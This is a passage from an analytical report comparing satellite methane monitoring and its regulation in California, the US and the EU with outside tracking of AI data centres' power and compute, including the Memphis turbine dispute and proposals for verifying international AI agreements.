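When the California Air Resources Board (CARB) notifies an oil or gas operator of a remotely detected plume, the operator must inspect the site, look for the source and report to CARB within 72 hours of the inspection. A message from Carbon Mapper or a newspaper doesn't trigger this duty.

Any leak found in the inspection must then be repaired by California's ordinary deadlines. These depend on the concentration of gas that an inspector measures at the leaking part, and range from 2 days for the most concentrated leaks to 14 days for the weakest that need repair. Operators can get more time if they are waiting for parts or can't safely shut down the equipment. The federal programme would also have relied on existing repair rules, but California's rules cover most of the equipment that an inspector is likely to find leaking, at both old and new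 wells, apart from the large exemption for heavy oil.

CARB also controls more of the process than EPA would have. The state buys the satellite data, so it doesn't need to certify outside notifiers or wait for one to report a leak.

Most of the project's repairs have been at landfills, whose operators had no such duty when the project began. In November 2025, CARB's board voted to require them to respond to remotely detected plumes too. If they respond faster once that requirement applies, that would be better evidence of the law's effect than anything available now.

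EPA's proposal would not affect California's rule, which rests on state law. But California produces only about 2% of US crude oil, and the largest American super-emitters are mostly in Texas, where operators have no equivalent duty.

### What the EU law requires

Regulation (EU) 2024/1787, the EU's methane law, took effect in August 2024. Inside the EU, oil and gas companies must search their equipment for leaks and repair those above set limits, usually starting within five days and finishing within 30. The companies' own surveys trigger these repairs. But the EU imports most of its oil and gas, so most of the methane from the fuel it burns escapes in other countries.

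The regulation requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to set up a public monitoring tool that uses satellite data, including data from the EU's own Copernicus programme, to show where large methane releases occur and how big they are. The regulation also creates a rapid reaction mechanism for super-emitter events that satellites detect. When the Commission has verified such an event, it notifies the country concerned and asks for information about the cause and the response.

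Outside the EU, the second tool is close to what UNEP already does. The Commission can't order Turkmengaz to dig up a pipeline, and a government that ignores UNEP's emails could ignore the Commission's too. But the Commission's request may be harder to ignore, because it also deals with these governments over trade and energy.

The law affects foreign producers mainly through its duties on importers. Since May 2025, importers have had to report where their fuel comes from and whether its producers measure methane. Under the original timetable, importers would have to show from 1 January 2027 that producers measured and reported methane to a standard equivalent to the EU's. This would apply to contracts signed or renewed since 4 August 2024, while for older contracts importers would only have to make reasonable efforts to meet the requirement. Importers would later have to report the fuel's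 methane intensity (emissions per unit of production), and finally show that it was below a maximum.

National authorities enforce the rules. For serious violations, governments must set the maximum fine at no less than 20% of a company's annual turnover, so an importer with sales of €10 billion could face a fine of €2 billion. Authorities may never impose a fine near that size, but a buyer negotiating a 15-year gas contract would have to take the possibility seriously.

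None of these duties requires an importer to stop buying from a site because a satellite has detected a plume there. The satellite data would instead give authorities a reason to question a producer's figures.

### The European delay

The Commission proposed postponing the methane rules for energy imports by one year. On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament voted for a three-year delay, by 341 votes to 225 with six abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *EU Parliament Backs Three-Year Delay to Methane Rules for Energy Imports* (2026). Parliament's position kept earlier deadlines for fuel linked to countries that face EU import restrictions. Euronews' *MEPs side with industry in vote to delay methane rules* (2026) presented the result as a victory for companies.

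Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a provisional deal on 19 November. The Council of the EU's *Methane regulation* (2026) describes it as a "targeted amendment" to safeguard energy supply. Parliament approved the deal a week later by 341 votes to 224, according to Votemap's *Deferral of obligations under the Methane Emissions Regulation*. The new dates in the table also come from Votemap, whose pages are AI-generated.

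| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Importers show that producers' methane monitoring is equivalent to the EU's | 1 January 2027 | 31 May 2030 |
| EU producers and importers report methane intensity | 5 August 2028 | 5 August 2030 |
| They show that intensity is below the maximum | 5 August 2030 | 5 August 2031 |

Euronews' *EU delays methane rules in latest retreat from Green Deal* (2026) calls this a two-year delay, which matches only the second row, though the first may still be compatible with it. Importers file their annual information by 31 May, so if the duty now starts with fuel imported in 2029, they would first have to prove compliance by 31 May 2030. The official text will settle this once the Council formally adopts it and the EU publishes it.

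The main argument for the delay was energy security. The EU is phasing out Russian gas and needs other suppliers, particularly of LNG. The centre-right European People's Party, the largest group in Parliament, said the postponement would protect supplies and keep prices affordable without abandoning the goal of cutting methane. An LNG exporter may buy gas from hundreds of wells, and this gas mixes in the pipeline before it reaches the terminal. If the exporter can't show how each producer measured its emissions, an importer facing a large fine might refuse the cargo, and the exporter could sell it in Asia instead.

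Some evidence suggests that January 2027 was too early. OGMP 2.0 expects only 38% of US oil and gas production to reach its highest level of measurement by 2027. But Europe buys at most about a tenth of the gas that the United States produces, so there could be enough well-measured gas. Matching that gas to European cargoes is difficult, but certificates could do it on paper, much as electricity suppliers match wind power to customers. Officials would have to prevent producers from selling the same certificate twice.

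Critics attribute the decision to political pressure. Jutta Paulus, who negotiated for the Greens, said, "The EU is bowing to the fossil fuel lobby and the Trump administration." The supply argument also leaves out the gas lost to leaks. The methane that the IEA thinks fossil fuel companies could save at no net cost comes to about 50 billion cubic metres a year, around 15% of the EU's annual gas use. Much of it is too far from a pipeline or LNG terminal to reach Europe, so it would not solve a shortage next winter, but cutting leaks could add to supply over several years.

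Both sides have a reasonable case on timing. A short delay with a certificate system would have dealt with most of the practical problem. Putting off proof of equivalent monitoring by more than three years, if Votemap's date is right, is harder to justify because many large exporters, including QatarEnergy, have already begun to measure their emissions.

The delay also weakens one of the few commercial pressures on Algeria, which sells gas to Europe, and Turkmenistan, which hopes to. Their state companies now have less reason to pay for measurement before 2030.

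### Better evidence, weaker rules

Satellites and aircraft helped make these duties possible. A law can't require operators to respond to outside detections until outsiders can detect leaks reliably, and the US threshold of 100 kg per hour is close to the smallest leak that good point-source imagers can find. Aerial surveys had also shown that routine inspections missed some very large sources. But the rules also depended on governments wanting to regulate methane. The Biden administration had made methane a priority, and the EU law was part of a broader climate programme.

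Political support then declined even as the evidence improved. MethaneSAT's team exposed the gap in EPA's Permian figures, and *Nature* published the Arizona tests 13 days before EPA proposed to abolish the Super Emitter Program. Inaccurate satellites were not among the reasons EPA gave for its proposal or European politicians gave for the delay. Confirming a leak with a more accurate satellite doesn't settle whether Congress gave EPA the authority to act on it or whether Europe can do without the gas it would turn away.

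Both governments might have weakened their rules further without the evidence. The EU postponed its requirements for importers but kept them, and the main changes don't affect the monitoring tool or the rapid reaction mechanism. But energy companies that had already spent money on measurement may have influenced that outcome as much as the data did. In the United States, the main obstacle to a full repeal is a vote in Congress that took place before most of today's satellites were in orbit.

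The Super Emitter Program might have been easier to defend if it had run for a few years first. Supporters can point to repairs in California, but they can't name a pipeline in Texas that a company fixed because of a federal notice. California's programme also has its own budget and a regulator that wants to continue. But these advantages also depend on politics, since a future governor could stop paying for the satellite data. The legal duty to act would then have little effect, because it applies only when CARB sends a notice.

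## What outsiders can observe of AI data centres

Satellites can photograph data centres as easily as gas plants, but the images don't show the chips inside. Outsiders therefore estimate AI compute from the cooling equipment and power supplies around the building, and from permits and company statements. Their estimates of a large site's electrical power are usually roughly right. They often can't tell who is using the chips, and photographs never show what the chips are being used for.

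### What a data centre looks like from above

The research group Epoch AI runs the most detailed public tracker of AI data centres, launched in November 2025. A year later, it covered 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power, meaning the electricity that servers and networking equipment can draw. Epoch AI estimates in its *Methodology* that on 3 December 2026 the tracker included 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Most of the tracked sites are in the United States. Sites below 100 MW are the easiest to miss, and together they could hold many chips.

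Analysts usually learn of a site from the news, a company announcement or a permit, then look for it in satellite images. They can tell an AI data centre from a warehouse by the combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Free images from Sentinel-2, which UNEP also uses to find methane, show cleared land and new roofs. Analysts need commercial images with pixels of about 30 cm or less to count the fans on a cooling unit.

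Outsiders count cooling fans because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. At a Google site in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document gave a water flow that converts to about 212 MW.

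Permits and grid connections can also be used to estimate a site's power demand. An air permit lists the backup generators, whose combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup. Utilities sometimes disclose the size of a grid connection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* quotes the Memphis utility as saying in May 2025 that one AI site was receiving 150 MW and had requested another 150 MW.

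Epoch AI compares as many of these sources as it can find. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it had six estimates ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and it settled on 147 MW. Agreement between sources is reassuring only if they are independent. A press release and a permit application may both describe the same plan, which the company can later change.

### How accurate the power estimates are

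When Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as one based on a known number of chips, its cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of that figure. These results probably overstate the model's accuracy, because the team had already adjusted it using the same comparisons. A better guide is Epoch AI's estimate that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which would leave about 20 of the 99 sites with larger errors. Climate TRACE's figures for individual US power plants often had much larger errors, though outside researchers measured those, whereas Epoch AI assessed its own.

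The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. It caught the error because the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but it might have missed a smaller error. The model also doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside.

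Company statements can be further from the truth than these estimates. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, his AI company's second Memphis site, had reached 1 GW. Epoch AI's satellite image showed only about 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI estimated that the site was still slightly below 1 GW of IT power in June.

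The Federation of American Scientists found a similar gap in the United Arab Emirates. The developer Khazna said in April 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman data centre were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but it also abandoned its original promise to open the site by September 2025.

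### A worked estimate, from chillers to calculations

On 8 September 2025 a satellite image of Colossus 2 showed 121 air-cooled chillers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that they could support 200 MW, or about 1.65 MW each. Two equations lead from there to the number of calculations the site could perform:

chips = IT power / power per chip

calculations = chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

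The example uses 2.0 kW per chip, which includes the chip's share of the power for other equipment in the servers and the network. Epoch AI's later figures for the site imply about 2.2 kW per Nvidia B200 chip, and an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis implies about 1.8 kW. Epoch AI's figures also imply that a B200 has a peak speed of 5 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second with the 8-bit numbers common in training. That is about two and a half times the speed of an H100, the older Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as its unit of compute.

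Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds. Chips average less than their peak speed over a training run, partly because they sit idle until data arrives from other chips. The example assumes an average of 35% of peak speed, with a range of 25% to 50%. Outsiders can't measure this percentage from a photograph.

| Step | Central estimate | Range | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 200 MW | 143–280 MW | 2.0 |
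| Number of B200 chips | 100,000 | 65,000–156,000 | 2.4 |
| Calculations in 90 days at peak speed | 3.9 × 10²⁷ | 2.5–6.0 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 |
| Calculations in 90 days of training | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 0.63–3.0 × 10²⁷ | 4.8 |

The first range uses Epoch AI's factor of 1.4, and each later range combines the extremes of the steps before it. If the errors are independent, the true value is unlikely to be near either end. The last row applies only if the whole site is used for training for all 90 days. If half the chips are answering users' questions instead, the training total is half as large.

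The range would be much wider if analysts didn't know the type of chip. Epoch AI often has to infer this from who owns the site and when it opened, assuming that chips start running about three months after they are sold. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Chinese site with Huawei chips has the compute of 81,000 H100s on 170 MW, or about 480 H100s per megawatt. Colossus 2 has the compute of nearly 1,200 per megawatt. An analyst who couldn't rule out chips like Huawei's would have to lower the bottom of the final range to about 0.26 × 10²⁷, making the top more than 11 times the bottom.

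SpaceX, which merged with Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, later disclosed in the filing for its share sale that the first cluster had about 110,000 chips and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the servers alone, and estimates the total IT power at 239 MW. The estimate from the chillers was therefore 16% too low for power and 9% too low for chips. The chip figure isn't an independent test, because the 2.2 kW per chip comes from the same filing.

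SemiAnalysis provides a better test. On 22 August 2025, it counted 119 chillers in an image and estimated that they could cool roughly 110,000 chips. SpaceX later gave the same number in a filing. But Musk had posted about the cluster before the filing, so SemiAnalysis may have had information beyond the image.

The site has grown quickly since then. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI put it at 1,246 MW, with the compute of 1.475 million H100s. Running at 35% of peak speed, it could do about 8 × 10²⁷ calculations in 90 days, nearly six times the earlier figure. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months, so trackers need recent images. They also need to know which chips will be installed next, but SpaceX hasn't said how much of its planned expansion will use Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, according to The Decoder.

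### Who uses the chips, and for what

A series of satellite images can show that a site exists, how big it is and roughly when it may start operating. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellites are better for tracking construction than operation, because a finished data centre changes little on the outside. Drones with thermal cameras can help show whether a site is running, but training a model and answering users' questions both produce heat, so detecting heat does not show which the site is doing.

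A data centre's user can change without any visible sign. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports that in May 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement to use all the compute at xAI's first Memphis site. Trackers learned from the agreement who would use the chips, which no photograph of the building could have shown. Other arrangements remain secret. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this as "speculative", even though Epoch AI has a very good estimate of the site's cooling.

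Totals for each AI developer are uncertain for the same reason. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind had compute equivalent to between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and half to serve users, but that split comes from reported figures, not images. Trackers who know that OpenAI uses a site still can't tell whether it is training a particular model there.

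In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about how many chips a data centre holds, what type they are or how much power they use. Epoch AI's results suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about power. They were largely right about the chips, since trackers still need sales data or company disclosures to identify which ones a data centre contains.

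### The gas turbines in Memphis

There seems to be no public case of a government acting on an outsider's estimate of AI compute. The best-documented case of outside observation leading to official action at an AI site was about air pollution. In June 2024 xAI began installing gas turbines at Colossus 1, which needed more electricity than the grid could yet supply.

Residents noticed xAI's turbines first. In August 2024, Pearson, Adams and colleagues wrote to the Shelby County Health Department on behalf of local groups and the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm (*xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits*). They had counted at least 18 turbines, partly from commercial satellite images, and the department had told them it had no permit applications for the site. A source close to xAI had said the company could run the turbines for 364 days without a permit. Pearson and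 colleagues argued that this exemption didn't cover turbines of that size, and asked the department to stop xAI from using them until it had a permit.

In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. Aerial photographs taken for the law center at the end of March showed 35. The mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said he had been in contact with xAI and that "there are 35, but there are only 15 that are on", according to *Elon Musk's xAI accused of pollution over Memphis supercomputer*, a press report reposted on e-mc2.gr. The law center then commissioned thermal images, which showed 33 of the 35 giving off heat, Gas Outlook reports. A thermal image records only one moment, and a turbine stays warm for a while after it stops. But it is very unlikely that 18 turbines in storage would all have been hot, so the images are strong evidence that the mayor was wrong.

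About two weeks later, the local chamber of commerce announced that xAI would remove some turbines. In June the law center sent xAI formal notice that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, intended to sue. xAI said the turbines were "operating in compliance with all applicable laws", and officials again cited the 364-day exemption, according to Fortune (2025).

The health department approved the permit for 15 turbines on 2 July. It told the law center that the temporary turbines were not relevant to that application, according to the Memphis Flyer. *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that none of the turbines had previously had a permit or controls on smog-forming pollution. xAI said the permitted turbines would have modern emissions controls. No public report shows that the department fined the company or ordered it to stop.

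The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* says xAI removed all the unpermitted turbines after the June notice, and a satellite image from October showed 12 turbines, within the permitted 15. The Federation of American Scientists describes this as a return to a limit officials had offered in 2024. But the health department had no application on file in August 2024, and xAI didn't apply until January 2025.

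The images and the threat of a lawsuit probably sped up the removal, but xAI would have needed fewer turbines anyway, because the utility was already supplying 150 MW in May 2025 and expected to add another 150 MW that autumn. It is even harder to credit the flights for the permit, because xAI had applied for it before they took place. The 2024 letter may have influenced that application.

In January 2026 the EPA stated that even portable or temporary turbines require permits, which supported the law center's position. By then xAI had installed more turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2. Neighbours had complained about the noise, and the news outlet Floodlight's *A different set of rules* showed thermal drone footage of the turbines. xAI applied for a permit for 41 of them in January, and Mississippi approved it in March. Regulators in both states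 responded to unpermitted turbines by issuing a permit.

The NAACP sued xAI in April under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens sue polluters. In June the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, and the Defense Department called the data centre critical to national security (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*). On 30 October a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and rejected xAI's argument that the turbines were "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*). The ruling didn't decide whether xAI had broken the law. If the case goes to trial, the NAACP will have to prove that xAI ran the turbines without a permit, so thermal footage could matter more than it did to regulators.

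### The proposal to drop public notice

Trackers and campaigners rely on air permits, and a federal proposal could make some of these permits harder to find. EPA's *Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements* (2026), which the agency's head signed on 1 July, would let states decide whether, when and how much to involve the public before authorising minor sources of air pollution. Federal rules currently require public notice and a chance to comment.

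Some very large data centres may count as minor sources of air pollution. A site with hundreds of diesel generators could pollute enough to be a major source if it ran them all year, but its owner can stay below the threshold by accepting a limit on their hours. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPA Proposal Threatens Public Notice for Some Data Center Air Permits* (2026), a statement from a group of former EPA staff, warns that without public review, nobody may notice faulty emissions calculations or limits that regulators can't enforce. The group adds that the proposal would also end the requirement to notify the EPA, and that some states would have to drop public notice because their laws forbid rules stricter than the federal ones.

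The EPA argues that the Clean Air Act leaves these decisions to the states, which could still choose to publish notices. If notice ended, trackers could still get the permits by searching state databases or filing public records requests, but they would first have to know that a project existed.

If states stopped publishing these documents, trackers would lose much of their information about future sites. Permit applications often include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name, which images can't show before construction starts. Trackers would also lose a way to check their methods. In Omaha, for example, a permit figure matched Epoch AI's cooling estimate.

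Satellites would still reveal a site once construction began, but that may not give much warning. At Colossus 2, which reused an existing warehouse, the first 110,000 chips started running less than eight months after land clearing began.

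## Where the comparison with AI compute holds and where it fails

Trackers can find a large data centre while it is still being built, and can usually estimate its power fairly well. The comparison with methane monitoring therefore works well for finding large sites. It works badly for most of the steps that follow, because a data centre is lawful, its owner wants it to keep running, and its exterior doesn't show what the chips are doing.

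The case for outside monitoring rests on five premises:

1. Outsiders can detect the activity.
2. They can name who is responsible.
3. The finding shows a breach of a rule, or a harm.
4. Someone is able and willing to act on it.
5. Outsiders can check whether the action worked.

All five have to hold, so improving the weakest helps most. Suppose 1,000 data centres are breaking some future rule on AI. If outsiders find 90% of them, name the right user at 60% of those they find, and can show a breach at 5% of those where they name the right user, they have 27 usable cases. Perfect detection would raise that to 30, whereas showing a breach twice as often would raise it to 54. The numbers are invented, but the gain from better satellites would probably be about as small as in this example.

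### Finding the sites

Data centres are easier to find than methane leaks in several ways. A flare may go out, vent methane for four hours and relight before any satellite passes. A data centre stays in one place for years, so a cloudy day only delays the next image, and analysts can compare images from every stage of construction.

Small sites are hard to monitor by satellite, whether for methane or AI compute. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In the test they rely on, an image classifier found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Large sites need cooling equipment that few other buildings have, while a small site's equipment looks like a hospital's. They acknowledge that this is only one test, and they expect deliberate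 concealment to make larger sites harder to find too.

There are also few enough large sites to check individually. A 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite puts the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325, which is probably an undercount. The same research estimates 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

Whether the small sites matter depends on the limit a rule sets. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed international agreements that would ban training runs above fixed limits, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. At the speed estimated for the first chips at Colossus 2, a 90-day run of 10²⁷ calculations would need about 140 MW, and satellites would easily find a site that size. A 90-day run of 10²⁴ would need a thousandth of that power. Satellites could therefore support the most permissive of these agreements but not the strictest.

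Methane and AI compute also both have several outside observers and weak official data. Down To Earth's *Plug the leaks* notes that inventories based on estimates had long understated methane emissions. For AI compute, there seems to be no public register of chips, and company statements can be wrong, as Musk's claim of 1 GW at Colossus 2 was. Outside estimates are most useful when official figures are poor or missing, so this similarity supports tracking data centres.

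### Naming the owner and the user

With methane, the company that runs the leaking equipment is usually the one that has to repair it, and California's regulator identified the owner of nearly every source it followed up. Owners of AI chips are also fairly easy to identify. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners.

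But the owner of a chip often rents it to someone else. Anthropic took over all the compute at xAI's first Memphis site without any visible change to the building.

A new US rule depends on this information. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips knowing that they will go to a data centre that supplies a significant amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies to these companies' subsidiaries. The United States already restricted exports of these chips to Chinese companies, and the new rule aims to stop companies getting round such restrictions by using data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence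 Technology* (2026).

Two identical buildings in Malaysia could therefore be treated differently under the law because only one has a Chinese customer. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule applies above 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of calculations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion calculations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives roughly 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s.

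At about 1 kW each, 750 H100s would draw 0.75 MW, far below the 10 MW at which satellite detection becomes reliable. The chips also don't need their own building. A 100 MW data centre could cross the threshold by renting less than 1% of its capacity to a Chinese company, and a satellite image wouldn't show which part was rented. The rule also counts the combined compute of data centres networked into one system, and images can't show those connections either.

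The Bureau of Industry and Security instead relies on data centres, chip factories and exporters, which must investigate who owns or controls the companies they supply. A data centre that takes on a Chinese customer after its chips arrive may need a licence. Those already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Recommendation systems run by online shops and social media companies are exempt, so officials sometimes need to know what the compute is for as well as who is using it.

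Satellite trackers could still help by identifying large new sites whose customers nobody has disclosed. An official could then ask the owner for contracts and payment records. The rule is too new for anyone to know how well this works, but customer records will almost certainly matter more than images. The EU's methane law similarly requires documents from importers instead of relying on images of the gas field.

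### A plume does harm, but a data centre is lawful

A methane plume warms the climate no matter who owns the well, why the gas was released or whether the release was legal. An image of a data centre shows only that someone has built one. The building could be used to train a dangerous model, forecast the weather or answer homework questions. It may not be for AI at all. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which can draw up to 500 MW.

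The comparison fails mainly because a photograph of a methane plume is evidence of harm even before anyone replies to questions about it, while a photograph of a data centre gives outsiders, at best, a reason to ask.

The gas turbines in Memphis are an exception. Campaigners could argue from the nonprofit law firm's thermal images of hot turbines alone that xAI was running equipment without a permit, because the turbines themselves were the possible violation. The images served much the same purpose as an image of a methane plume. They did not show whether xAI was using its compute safely.

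Methane monitors can also compare their measurements with a regulatory threshold. In the US, emissions of 100 kg per hour would have triggered a duty for operators to investigate, although the programme behind that threshold is now suspended. Few rules base a duty on an amount of compute, and those that do often use a quantity that outsiders cannot observe. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of some models partly according to the number of calculations used in training. A tracker can estimate how many calculations a site could perform in 90 days, but not how many were used to train a particular model.

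Governments could write rules that fit what satellites can see. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that the first few US-Soviet nuclear arms treaties relied entirely on remote verification, and satellites could help count missiles of various types. Satellites could similarly check a limit on the electrical power of a single AI site, at least for sites nobody was hiding. But such a limit would restrict harmless uses along with dangerous ones, and a developer could avoid it by spreading its work over several smaller sites. A rule about dangerous training runs would fit the purpose better, but checking it would require evidence from inside the building.

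### Why anyone would act

An operator often benefits from repairing a methane leak. Bloomberg Philanthropies describes emissions from super-emitters as some of the cheapest to cut, often with simple repairs that cost little or nothing. The Texas pipeline that Tanager-1 spotted was losing about $44,000 of gas a day, so its operator had a reason to want the leak found.

A developer has the opposite incentive, because it paid for the compute. At a hypothetical rent of $2 per chip per hour, a site with 100,000 chips earns $4.8 million a day. Switching it off would cost the owner more than 100 times what the Texas leak was costing the pipeline company, not counting any advantage the owner might lose to competitors.

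Many of California's notices worked because the operator hadn't known about the leak. A developer already knows about its own data centres, so a notice about them could not work in this way. But a cloud provider might not know that a customer belongs to a restricted parent company, and a tip about that customer could lead to action much as a leak notice does.

The Chinese experiment with pollution complaints is therefore a better guide to AI than California's notices, because Chinese regulators already had the readings. But the plants in that experiment had broken legal limits. A campaigner who publicises a lawful data centre has no violation to complain about, and an owner who wants to impress investors might welcome the attention.

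Governments may also want the compute, as the US government's support for xAI in the turbine case suggests. The position is similar in Turkmenistan, where the government that receives a methane alert owns the company responsible. A rival government would be more willing to act on a finding about an American or Chinese data centre, but it can't send inspectors there without permission.

Governments might have other ways to apply pressure over AI compute that they lack over methane. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of those chips. A few governments can therefore restrict the supply of new chips to a company or country that breaks the rules. Nobody has similar control over an operator that already has a gas field and a leaking pipe. However, the threat is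 weaker against someone who already has enough chips.

### Checking the result in time

Several satellite images showing no plume, together with a report from the operator, can give good evidence that a methane leak has stopped. Satellites could also confirm that a company had demolished a data centre or abandoned construction, and thermal images might show that it had switched a site off. Satellites couldn't confirm that the company had stopped training a particular model, because the chips would stay just as hot if it used them to serve customers instead.

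Delay also matters more for AI compute than for methane. Stopping a leak after three months still prevents all the methane that would have escaped later. If a developer finishes a prohibited training run in three months, closing the data centre afterwards doesn't undo it, because the developer can copy the model and run it elsewhere. The slowest timetable that the IEA and UNEP propose for methane alerts allows 90 days for a full answer. That would be too late for such a training run, so monitors of AI compute would need to raise questions while the data centre is being built, or continuously check how its chips are used.

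### What researchers on AI agreements propose

Researchers who study how countries might verify an AI agreement mostly treat satellites as one tool among many. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods and groups them by the cooperation they need.

| Cooperation needed | Methods |
|---|---|
| None from the country under suspicion | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence |
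| The country lets inspectors in | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers |
| Chip-making countries agree on hardware rules | Chips that report their location or signal a prohibited use |

They consider the methods that need no permission "a valuable starting point", which can reveal large facilities and unusual chip imports. But they accept that these methods are poor at detecting determined concealment or violations in software, such as an unauthorised training run. For those, they look to inspections and changes to the chips. They also describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check governments' declarations and plan its inspections. That seems the most promising role for images of data centres, since inspectors could use them to choose which sites to visit and then find out on site what the images can't show.

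Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more sceptical about images. They divide verification into four tasks: confirming that a developer used its compute as declared, confirming that those uses complied with the rules, ruling out undeclared uses of known data centres, and ruling out hidden data centres. They consider satellite images useful only for the last task, and only as a supplement. They describe a "large leap" from locating a data centre to determining its use.

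They rank images this low because they think such methods either can't complete any of the four tasks or could clearly be evaded. They also point out that a country planning to cheat would do so where it was least likely to be caught, so the weakest task limits the whole regime's detection rate. If satellites found 99% of hidden data centres but inspectors noticed only 10% of violations in declared ones, the country would cheat in a declared data centre, and the regime's real detection rate would be close to 10%.

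Baker and colleagues favour six largely separate sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence agencies. The technical methods still need a lot of research, while the human ones could start sooner because they don't depend on new or complex technology. The human methods might work because large AI projects involve many people who could talk. OpenAI's report on its GPT-4 model listed 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. Baker and colleagues warn that this advantage could shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering.

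The two groups disagree less than they seem to. If an agreement limits the size of data centres, Wasil and colleagues are right that remote sensing is a good place to start. If it limits what developers do with the chips, as most of the rules that Baker and colleagues discuss would, images can do little more than identify places to investigate.

Some proposed tools would provide evidence that satellite images can't. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre's chips and the outside world, which would provide raw evidence of how a developer uses the chips. It leaves the search for undeclared data centres to other methods. A tracker with satellite images could help with that search.

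*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as possible now, though they need a lot of staff and can't monitor a site continuously. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often substitute for technical tools that don't exist yet.

The difficulty is getting permission for on-site inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to such inspections held up arms control agreements during the Cold War. In the 1990s, the US drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. AI companies would probably object for the same reason. The paper suggests inspecting only the largest sites and checking randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the monitoring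 equipment. The New START nuclear treaty, which allowed 18 inspections a year, is a precedent for strictly limited visits.

This research covers much less about what happens after someone finds a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the response out of their analysis, and Wasil and colleagues treat enforcement as a separate question. Baker and colleagues list some options, including sanctions, export controls and ending one's own compliance. For an ambiguous finding, they suggest a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and finally a temporary pause or partial penalties. That order is sensible, but the initial request may go unanswered. UNEP has been asking governments to explain methane leaks since 2023, and most of its alerts still get no reply.

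### Lessons for designing a monitor

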